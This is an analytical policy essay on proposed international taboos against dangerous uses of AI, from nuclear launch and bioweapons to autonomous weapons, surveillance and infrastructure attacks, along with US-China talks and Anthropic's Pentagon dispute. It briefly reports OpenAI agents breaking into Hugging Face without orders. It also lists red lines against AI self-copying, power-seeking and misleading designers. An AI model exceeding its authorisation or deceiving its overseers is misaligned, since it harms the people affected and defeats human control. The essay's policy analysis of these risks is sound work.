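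The organisers give examples of limits on use and limits on behaviour, without endorsing any particular one. A limit on use binds people and governments, for instance by forbidding mass surveillance. A limit on behaviour restricts what an AI system is able to do, such as copying itself without permission. The engineers who build the system must comply with it before anyone has decided to misuse the system, so it is closer to a ban on possession than to a ban on use.

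Leading Chinese and Western scientists drew up a shorter list in Beijing in March 2024, at one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that began in 2023. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five limits, all on behaviour: no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its designers about whether it might do these things. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, drawn up in Venice later that year, added that developers must show their national authorities that their systems will not cross such lines.

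In *HRC63*, his September 2026 speech to the Human Rights Council, UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk urged the countries that host AI or belong to its supply chains to unite around "agreed red lines", with independent verification (Türk, 2026). He did not list the lines. He was right to address those countries, because only a few can train the most capable systems or make the chips for them, and a norm they rejected would achieve little.

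### Letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons

The narrowest candidate taboo would forbid governments from letting an AI system order a nuclear strike. The *Global Call* would extend it to other critical decisions in nuclear command, and describes it as a principle the United States and China already accept.

A government might automate the decision to launch nuclear weapons because it fears an attack that kills its leaders before they can respond. By most accounts, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in the 1980s for this reason. If its sensors detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with Moscow, it would pass the authority to launch to a few officers in a bunker. Soviet planners reportedly considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. Amodei worries that powerful AI might find ways to locate nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches.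 A government that expected this would have more reason to automate its retaliation.

The legitimate uses closest to this one are early warning and planning. It is easy to draw a line at the order itself, since either a person or a machine gives it, but much harder to draw one before that point. Suppose a president has ten minutes to decide, and an AI system has interpreted the radar data, estimated the enemy's intentions and ranked the possible responses. The president still makes the decision, but has little basis for disagreeing with the system. Amodei counts AI advice on strategy, which he calls a "virtual Bismarck", among the uses where it is hard to set a limit, because democracies also need good advice.

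Of the candidate taboos, one against letting AI decide whether to start a nuclear war would probably require the least sacrifice from governments, since few leaders want to give up that decision. The taboo would therefore prevent something that was already unlikely, but the consequences of a single mistake would justify having it.

### Making biological and chemical weapons with AI

Governments have already banned these weapons, and the ban applies whether a chemist or an AI system designs them. Campaigners could therefore add a narrower rule to the ban, that nobody may use AI to help make such weapons and no developer may release a system that gives substantial help.

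The *Statement on Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, describes two ways AI could increase the danger of biological attacks. It could give attackers the knowledge and troubleshooting help they lack and, perhaps further in the future, make it possible to design pathogens that spread more easily or cause worse disease than natural ones.

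Stigma will not deter terrorists who want to kill as many people as possible, and some may want a weapon precisely because it horrifies everyone else. Governments have more to lose from stigma, but AI could help a government that has decided to cheat hide its weapons programme. A programme that relied on AI might need far fewer staff than the Soviet biological programme did, and so have fewer people who could defect and reveal it.

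Much of modern medicine involves legitimate work that is close to developing biological weapons. A model that predicts how a virus might escape the immune system is useful for designing both vaccines and weapons. This makes it hard to tell in a laboratory whether research has crossed the limit, although the violation is clear once a weapon exists.

A limit on the AI system itself raises another difficulty. The scientists in Beijing wanted to rule out systems that "substantially increase" people's ability to design these weapons, so someone has to decide how much help beyond what a textbook or search engine offers is too much. Experts can set a threshold and test systems against it, but the public is unlikely to feel the same revulsion at a failed test as at a gas attack. This part of the rule would therefore depend more on regulation than on taboo.

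### Autonomous weapons that kill people

The *Global Call* suggests prohibiting weapons that kill people without "meaningful human control and clear human accountability". Armed forces want such weapons because a drone that can complete an attack alone is more likely to succeed when jamming cuts the radio link to its operator. Software also reacts faster than people, and one operator can send out many drones at once. Amodei argues that drones have been key to Ukraine's defence and would probably be key to Taiwan's.

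Armies may already have crossed this line. Türk said he was horrified by reports that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians in August 2026, and noted that Ukraine had reportedly tested such weapons in the field too. The Insider's *Верховный комиссар ООН по правам человека предупредил об экзистенциальном риске от ИИ* says the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with experimental AI guidance occurred in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July. That attack also killed three people, so both accounts may describe the same event.

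Türk joined the calls for an urgent ban on weapons that kill without human involvement. In August the United Nations and the ICRC had renewed a joint appeal for bans and restrictions (Keaten, 2026, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*). They warned that a race towards greater autonomy in weapons was "already well underway" (Fortune, 2026).

Some autonomous weapons are much less controversial. For decades warships have carried guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, because sailors cannot react in time. The ICRC has therefore proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest. The landmine treaty similarly bans mines that a person sets off but permits those that only a vehicle can trigger. The distinction is reasonably clear in principle but harder to apply in practice, since a drone that attacks a truck also kills the driver.

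"Human control" is harder to define. Amnesty International USA warns that AI systems that select targets risk becoming "rubber-stamping mechanisms for killing at scale", even when a person makes the final decision. An operator who approves a new target every few seconds technically follows the rule but has no time to check anything. The rule also would not resolve Amodei's main fear, that a handful of people could command a drone army without needing anyone else's cooperation, because having one loyal officer approve every strike would count as human control.

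Military value is the biggest obstacle to a taboo, since both sides in Ukraine depend on drones. A drone that must wait for permission over a jammed radio link may lose its target. A rule requiring it to wait could therefore fail in a serious war, as the submarine rules of the 1930s did, because obeying it would sacrifice too much military value.

### Mass surveillance and propaganda

Amodei draws "bright red lines" against domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. He treats autonomous weapons and strategic advice as harder cases because democracies may need both to defend themselves. He sorts these uses by whether they are ever justified, not by whether outsiders can tell when a government has crossed the line. Surveillance and propaganda are among the least clear candidates for a taboo by that second test.

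AI surveillance appeals to governments because it could help them find opponents before they organise. Autocrats today need police officers, soldiers and informers to carry out their orders, and some of these people refuse to do the worst things. Amodei fears that AI would remove this limit. He cites China's use of AI surveillance against the Uyghurs. Türk named Angola, Myanmar and Serbia as countries where digital surveillance is becoming a more powerful tool of repression. Democratic governments want the same technology to find terrorists and criminals, and they may not want to give up the option of using it more widely.

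Ordinary policing and mass surveillance differ mostly in scale and purpose. A city may install cameras to find stolen cars and later use the same cameras to record who attends a protest. A rule forbidding governments to use AI to infer individuals' political loyalties would be clearer than a rule against mass surveillance, because it would prohibit a specific act rather than an amount of surveillance. Officials could still claim to be looking for extremists.

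A taboo on AI propaganda would be harder still to establish, since every government tries to persuade people. The *Global Call* suggests a ban on using AI systems to manipulate large populations if the systems are demonstrably more persuasive than human experts. Applying this ban would require measuring persuasiveness and agreeing on when persuasion becomes manipulation. The organisers' suggested ban on AI systems that pretend to be human is much clearer, but propagandists could label their chatbots as AI and keep using them.

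According to the organisers, all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, including China, have adopted a recommendation against using AI for mass surveillance and social scoring. The recommendation is not binding, and it is vague enough that governments can easily accept it by describing their own monitoring as something else, so its wide adoption is weak evidence of a norm.

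### Attacks on civilian infrastructure

Another candidate is a taboo that would forbid governments to use AI to break into and disable power grids, water supplies, hospitals and similar systems. It also has an older rule to build on, since the law of war already forbids attacks on civilian objects.

A government might want to black out an enemy's cities at the start of a war, or threaten to do so in a crisis. American prosecutors say hackers working for Russian military intelligence cut off power to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine in December 2015, before modern AI systems could help them. AI could help such hackers find more weaknesses and exploit them faster. Amodei notes that attackers have already used AI in large-scale cyberattacks, including espionage for states.

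Defenders need the same skills as attackers. Herzog, Berke and colleagues report in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (2026) that Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April because it could discover and exploit unknown security flaws. A company also has to find those flaws to repair its own software. Spies break into foreign networks too, and a power company that discovers an intruder may not know whether the intruder wants to copy files or cut off the electricity later.

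The older rule is also less firm than it sounds, because armies use electricity too. In 1999 NATO deliberately blacked out much of Serbia by dropping graphite filaments on its power stations. A government could argue that hacking a grid is more humane than bombing it, as Germany argued in 1915 that gas was no crueller than shells. It would find it harder to defend an attack on a hospital or a city's drinking water. A taboo that began with those targets would have a clearer limit and restrict armed forces less.

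Scientists and campaigners have instead mostly proposed limits on what AI systems can do. The Beijing statement covers cyberattacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm", which would include ordinary bank fraud. The World Economic Forum (2025) lists breaking into computer systems as a possible red line for AI behaviour. This limit is simpler but would need an exception for authorised security testing. Limits on AI behaviour would also cover attacks that nobody ordered, such as the one on Hugging Face.

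Cyberattacks may also lack the horror that helped earlier campaigns. Amodei expects them to kill far fewer people than biological attacks could, and thinks defenders have some hope of keeping up.

| Forbidden act | Main temptation | Legitimate use next to it | Older norm to build on | How bright the limit is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI orders a nuclear launch | Guaranteeing retaliation | Early warning and planning | Nuclear taboo | Bright for the order, faint for advice |
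| AI helps to make biological or chemical weapons | Killing many people with few experts | Medicine and vaccine research | Bans on possession | Bright for a finished weapon, faint in the laboratory |
| Autonomous weapons kill people | Overcoming jamming and saving soldiers | Missile defence | Landmine ban | Fairly clear on paper, hard to see in battle |
| AI runs mass surveillance or propaganda | Detecting and preventing opposition | Policing and public information | Human rights law | Faint, because scale and purpose decide |
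| AI attacks civilian infrastructure | Coercing an enemy | Security testing | Protection of civilians in war | Clearer for hospitals and water than for power |

### Where Chinese and Western scientists agree

Chinese and Western scientists agree most readily on dangers that threaten both sides from outside. The list they signed in Beijing includes weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not surveillance, propaganda, autonomous weapons or nuclear launch. The signatories included Andrew Yao, one of China's best-known computer scientists, and the Western researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

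The dialogues moved further in this direction in April 2026, when Yao, Bengio and others signed a declaration in London. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that they asked states to recognise the spread of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat. They expected that within a year people with minimal technical skill would have some of a state's cyberattack capabilities. Both Washington and Beijing would suffer if this happened, and neither has to admit wrongdoing to oppose it.

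The *Global Call* has broader support but commits its signatories to less. Yao, the Tsinghua professors Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue Lan, and the Chinese AI company Z.ai all signed it. The organisers use mass surveillance as an example, but signatories did not have to endorse it. The organisers report that six subjects came up in every workshop they held: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and the safety of children. Mass surveillance was not one of them, although The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), a report on related expert discussions, has a chapter on human rights and justice.

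A scientist in Beijing can oppose bioterrorism without criticising the Communist Party, but would take a much greater risk by signing a statement against domestic surveillance. The Beijing list was also convenient for American participants, since it did not mention the weapons their armed forces were developing. Agreement among scientists helps identify rules that both governments might accept, but these rules mostly restrain third parties or AI developers and do little to stop either government from misusing AI.

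Chinese officials have shown some interest. Several attended the Beijing meeting, according to Digital Watch's *Western and Chinese researchers identify ‘red lines’ to prevent AI existential risks*. In *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), MIRI, an American research institute that wants governments to restrain AI development, quotes President Xi Jinping's call in July 2026 to "prevent abuses and malicious use" and keep AI under human control. But Chinese officials and Western researchers may mean different things by these terms. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert commentary from Stanford, suggests that the Party may understand "human control" more broadly than Western safety researchers do, as preserving human judgement and power in general. "Malicious use" can also be read broadly, since a government could apply it to a dissident's website as well as a terrorist's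 pathogen.

### The nuclear analogy and its critics

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Critics of the comparison point out that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy, unlike nuclear weapons, which are a narrow class of military technology. Private companies lead AI's development, software is hard to monitor, experts disagree about the dangers, and AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima.

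These objections are strong against proposals to control AI as governments control uranium, but weaker against a taboo, because a taboo can forbid an act rather than a technology. The nuclear taboo did not stop countries from building reactors or treating cancer with radiation. Lamberth and Scharre, whose work Hatz includes, likewise favour limits on specific, well-defined military capabilities over broad bans on AI.

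The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that nuclear technology had no natural boundary between peaceful and dangerous uses. She observes that governments had to negotiate the boundary, and that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons involved disagreement about where it lay. Governments could negotiate boundaries for AI too, even if it has no natural ones.

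A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, so everyone can tell that someone has broken the nuclear taboo. The use of AI usually leaves no such evidence. An epidemic or a blackout looks the same whether or not AI helped cause it, but people can condemn the harm without knowing if AI was involved. With nuclear launch and autonomous weapons, the offence is the machine's role in the decision, and a missile looks the same whether a person or a machine ordered it. Detecting a violation would therefore require evidence of how the decision was made, and perhaps only the government responsible would have it.

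AI is also more widely held than nuclear weapons, so more countries might have to respect a taboo, depending on the act it covers. A taboo on automated nuclear launch would need only the nine countries that have nuclear weapons, but dozens of governments could acquire tools for mass surveillance or small autonomous drones. The most capable AI systems are still concentrated in the United States and China, but once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can copy them. Hatz notes that this has no direct nuclear parallel.

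A taboo on certain uses of AI could also develop despite the prestige AI brings. Hatz cites a study by Joslyn Barnhart that uses the space race to show how the desire for prestige can drive technological competition, and suggests that the United States and China may compete over AI in a similar way. Governments that take pride in AI will not accept a ban on possessing it, but nuclear weapons brought prestige too, and a taboo on using them still developed. Prestige might even help if respected AI powers were expected not to use AI in certain ways, much as governments once treated abstaining from gas as a mark of civilisation.

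Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, partly because nuclear history shows what to avoid. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, for example, the United States proposed placing dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. One of the studies Hatz reviews concludes that a rival will not see an AI proposal as fair if it locks in another country's lead.

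Hatz left out works that argue for extending existing law to particular uses of AI, such as weapons. This was a sensible way to limit the review, but it excluded much of the writing likely to argue for taboos on use. The review is therefore better evidence about proposals to control the technology than about proposals for such taboos.

### Whether autocracies could share the taboo

The obvious objection to Amodei's norm against "AI-enabled totalitarianism" is that it targets a form of government, so the governments that most need restraining cannot share it. The Soviet Union could observe the taboo against using nuclear weapons without giving up communism. If the Chinese Communist Party believes that surveillance keeps it in power, it will see foreign disapproval as a minor drawback to continuing.

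Rivals also have less to offer each other in return for giving up domestic repression. In a war, each side can hold back from using gas in the hope that the other will too. But if the United States stops monitoring its own citizens, China gains nothing that would give it a reason to do the same, and China's surveillance of its own people does the United States no immediate harm.

Amodei's other proposals are likely to increase Beijing's suspicion. He wants a coalition of democracies strong enough to "contain" autocracies, and to help democratic intelligence services "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". His limit on surveillance covers only a government's surveillance of its own population. A Chinese official could fairly conclude that the proposed rules would forbid the Chinese government's methods of staying in power while permitting American efforts to weaken that government.

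Amodei ranks democracies second only to the Chinese Communist Party among the governments and companies that worry him, since AI could let a few officials get around the safeguards that normally keep armies and spies from turning on their own citizens. Democracies could therefore adopt the taboo to protect their citizens even if no autocracy did, though it would not restrain a rival.

Apartheid is a stronger counterexample. In 1973 the UN General Assembly adopted a convention that declared South Africa's system of racial rule a crime against humanity. The South African government did not share this norm, because its power rested on apartheid. Other countries gradually isolated it through boycotts and sanctions, and the system ended in the early 1990s. Historians disagree about how much the outside pressure contributed, but the case shows that a norm against a form of rule can spread without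 the consent of its target. But South Africa was a medium-sized country that depended on foreign trade and loans, while China is far larger and sells surveillance equipment to many governments.

A narrower taboo, against AI-run propaganda aimed at foreign populations, might have a better chance with rivals. Both Washington and Beijing fear that the other will use AI to manipulate their citizens, so each might value such a rule. Like the taboos on gas and nuclear weapons, it would restrict what governments do to each other. But democracies would have to accept limits on their own influence campaigns, and would worry that Beijing would use the rule to justify censoring foreign news. The rule would also leave China free to monitor and indoctrinate its own people, the abuse that worries Amodei most.

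## What governments and AI companies have agreed to so far

Governments have agreed to few limits on their use of AI, and most readily to limits on things they had little wish to do. The United States and China have both said that a human should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Their armed forces do want autonomous weapons, and a Geneva conference on those weapons ended in November 2026 with a plan for two more years of talks. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic because the company would not let it use AI for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Amodei's taboo was supposed to begin with democracies voluntarily limiting such uses.

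### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols include a ban on blinding lasers. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new rule. In 2019 the members endorsed non-binding principles, including that international law applies to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them.

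Campaigners hoped to make more progress at the review conference of December 2021. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reports that Russia, the United States and other countries resisted, and that the conference sent the subject back to a group of government experts. Russia did not want to commit itself in advance. The United States preferred a non-binding text, which it thought would help clarify what international law already required. Switzerland, speaking also for Germany, complained that some countries had abused the consensus rule.

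The experts made some progress over the next five years. They agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the next review conference, but not on whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

Large majorities at the United Nations have supported new rules. The General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4. The United States voted for it but against a similar resolution in 2025. In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's disarmament committee backed a call for negotiations.

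The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding agreement. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Reuters, as summarised in Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The Guardian blamed Russia in particular for dragging out the talks, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. The talks ended on the morning of Saturday 21 November after a night of bargaining.

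The members asked the experts to develop an instrument within two years and to recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. A News reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", although Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement finished by the end of 2026. Nakamitsu stressed that a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross said it regretted the missed opportunity and urged governments to act on the call by the 163 states.

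Campaigners were harsher. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, criticized a "watered-down mandate", according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit concerned with AI's dangers, complained that states had decided to keep talking for a fourteenth year while the weapons "enable atrocities".

The campaigners are probably closer to the truth than Nakamitsu, because the experts also work by consensus, and the governments that opposed binding rules in 2026 can do so again in 2028. Nakamitsu still has a point, since in 2021 the members would not even agree to draft an instrument.

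The vote of 163 states also overstates support for a treaty. General Assembly resolutions are not binding, and an "instrument" can be a political declaration, so a government that dislikes binding rules can vote in favour without giving up much. Support from about 100 countries for binding rules is the better measure. LB.ua counts Ukraine among the countries that favoured a protocol or would accept one, which is notable because Ukraine relies so heavily on drones. However, accepting a protocol in principle commits Ukraine to little until it knows what the protocol would forbid.

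States that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could write one without objectors such as Russia and the United States, as was done for landmines. Campaigners suggested this after talks failed in 2021. But the result might resemble the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which 122 states adopted in 2017 and no nuclear-armed state has joined. Its supporters hope it will increase the stigma against nuclear weapons. A treaty on autonomous weapons could also increase stigma, but it would have less effect on the armies most likely to use them.

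### How battlefield practice sets a norm

Armies will keep fighting while the experts draft rules, and the armies' conduct may set norms first. People learn what to expect of states largely by watching them. The political scientists Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss have argued since 2018 that armed forces shape norms on autonomous weapons by designing, testing and using them, often without public debate about what is acceptable.

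Suppose an army gives its drones software that can finish an attack after jamming has cut the link to the operator. At first commanders allow this only against vehicles, in areas without civilians. The enemy copies the software. Both sides find that they miss targets because of the restriction, so they relax it, and training manuals soon describe the looser procedure as normal. Factories build thousands of drones that depend on it. When negotiators try to define "human control", several armies will want a definition that covers what they already do. The accepted standard will have changed without any government announcing that machines may kill people on their own.

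The law can change in the same way. Customary international law, which binds states without a treaty, develops from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires or permits it. If governments openly use autonomous weapons against people and others do not protest, lawyers can later cite the silence as acceptance. Violations by both sides had similarly weakened the submarine rules by the time of the Nuremberg trials.

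Governments may also stay silent because they do not know what happened. A News points out that public information does not always show how much a human was involved in a particular attack. An army can therefore give its weapons more autonomy without having to justify the change.

How armies use autonomous weapons could still favour restraint. Activists quoted by the Associated Press say that armies have in some places used drones that can strike on their own, but have not deployed them widely. As long as such attacks are rare, a government that carries one out has to justify it. Pope Leo XIV and humanitarian groups want rules before the weapons become too common to regulate easily, and the history of lasers and landmines supports their view.

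Armed forces can also build habits of restraint through their own rules. A 2012 Pentagon directive required autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A generation of officers who learned to apply that rule might come to see it as part of their profession. But the word "appropriate" gives the Pentagon wide discretion, and a later administration can rewrite the directive without anyone else's approval.

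### Human control over nuclear launch

In November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, in a paper for a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In December 2024 the US Congress included in the annual defence act a statement of policy favouring human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

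The Lima statement is a single sentence that defines no terms and provides no way to check compliance. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the AI-generated warnings and advice that inform it. It is still useful because Chinese and American officials who want to automate more of their nuclear forces now have to explain how their plans fit their own president's promise.

Four of the nine nuclear-armed states have made the commitment, while Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have joined neither statement. Russia's absence matters most because it has one of the two largest arsenals and inherited Perimeter, the Soviet system for passing on launch authority if the leadership died.

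Other countries have tried to apply the principle more generally. In late 2025 more than 100 countries in the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted for a resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems, which urged nuclear states to keep humans in control. The United States and Russia were among the few that voted against it. A government can accept human control and still refuse to let states without nuclear weapons tell it how to run its command systems. But the United States had already endorsed the principle twice, so its vote suggests that it wants to keep the commitment on its own terms.

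Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin had a chance to bring Russia in when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Their joint declaration repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Republic World's *Russia, China, US Adopt 'Declaration Towards Peace', Commit To Nuclear Risk Reduction* mentions no promise about AI.

The declaration also bears on Amodei's idea of prosecuting officials for crimes against humanity. The three presidents agreed that the immunities of state officials are "of paramount importance" and that the International Criminal Court must not abuse its jurisdiction. The leaders of the two main AI powers have now jointly declared their opposition to much of what such prosecutions would require.

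### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. In Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents and to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The name comes from Trump, who thinks the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake.

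Trump ruled out anything more ambitious as the summit ended. He told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it was at least a year ahead of China and meant to stay ahead. He was also reluctant to share much, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a fuller account of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgement in command, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. Bessent said the countries should have no illusions about their differences and would go on competing.

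An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If a swarm of American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company without orders, the way OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might mistake it for the start of a war. A prompt warning from Washington could help, provided that Beijing believed it. But the warning would be an embarrassing admission, and a government might delay it until it understood what had gone wrong. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Existing channels have failed for political reasons. In February 2023, after American fighters shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

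The day after the Shenzhen summit of 18 and 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed there to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of the agreement from the interview. In one, humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in the other, "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

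The broader promise would forbid a drone to choose its own human targets, while the narrower one would allow it as long as a general had ordered the offensive. Generals already order offensives, so the narrower promise would change almost nothing. The public account of the understanding comes from a treasury secretary, who does not command troops. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains the understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

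China's account is vaguer about weapons. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure it "always remains under human control". This is compatible with Bessent's version but does not confirm it. The Chinese summary also included a promise of more cooperation on AI, though the summit ended without a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

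An informal understanding can still restrain governments if it makes clear what each side can expect of the other. This one does not, because the two presidents have yet to say which decisions humans must make. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. He fears that commanders under pressure will come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless they know in advance which decisions are reserved for humans.

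Neither the United States nor China has offered to slow the development of AI. In Shenzhen, Trump told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Xi's published remarks were about safety and human control, and did not address the pace of development. Trump has sometimes been more open to regulation. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules and would work on them together, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

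Bessent insisted that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". American policy that week supports his claim. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, and the new rules took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. China threatened countermeasures. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that AI safety talks had probably become less likely after a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. Guo's reason was that Beijing could see the American government fighting with itself and did not know whom to talk to.

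### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 and was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. But it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude, its main model, for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful use", according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

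Amodei said the company could not "in good conscience" agree. He accepted that the military should make operational decisions, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, and argued that the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use. He also thought current AI systems were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. This last objection is narrower than a taboo because it would no longer apply if the systems became reliable.

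On 27 February 2026 Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated it a supply chain risk, a label that American officials had normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in defence work. Other government departments may still use Claude.

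The Pentagon had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down one designation. The law behind it concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that a supplier enforcing its contract in good faith was not an adversary in this sense. She also found that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example" of the company and had violated its freedom of speech, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

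A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The second law covers anyone who might "manipulate" how a product works, and the majority reasoned that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that its motives were irrelevant. They also found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract dispute, not to punish Anthropic for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced terms the government disliked.

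The case is still open. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear it, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably grant the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

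Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. He said its terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. If so, the dispute covers much more than the two uses Anthropic emphasises. Yet the armed forces had used its models to support operations in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed, according to CNBC reporting relayed by Freedom Bunker.

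Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The company can evidently afford the loss, since it went public on 19 November at a value of almost $2 trillion. A smaller supplier might not survive the same treatment, and its managers can foresee this before they write their own terms.

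### Pledges that companies have dropped

Google once had a broader pledge than Anthropic's. In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone video, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed both promises in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, and his colleague James Manyika wrote in a blog post that a global competition for leadership in AI was under way and that democracies should lead. OpenAI had dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses a year earlier.

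A government in a race might give the same reason for abandoning a rule. Google made its pledge in 2018 under pressure from employees and kept it while that required little sacrifice, but by 2025 its managers evidently expected less opposition from staff or more advantage from defence work. Anthropic kept to its exceptions even when that required a large sacrifice, which is stronger evidence of conviction, though its reputation for safety also gave it a commercial reason to do so.

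Other pledges concern the development of AI more than its use. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including the Chinese firm now called Z.ai, promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Each company sets its own limits, and no government enforces them.

Even a company that keeps its word can do little to restrain a state. The Pentagon has other suppliers and gave similar contracts to Google, OpenAI and xAI in the summer of 2025. A company's refusal will hold a government back only if the company's competitors also refuse or their products are clearly worse.

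Technical limits may last longer than promises. McNamara and Rusk had electronic locks fitted to nuclear weapons, and a model trained to refuse certain tasks works a little like such a lock. But McNamara and Rusk were limiting weapons that their own government controlled, whereas Anthropic was limiting what its customer could do, and the appeals court treated that as the security risk.

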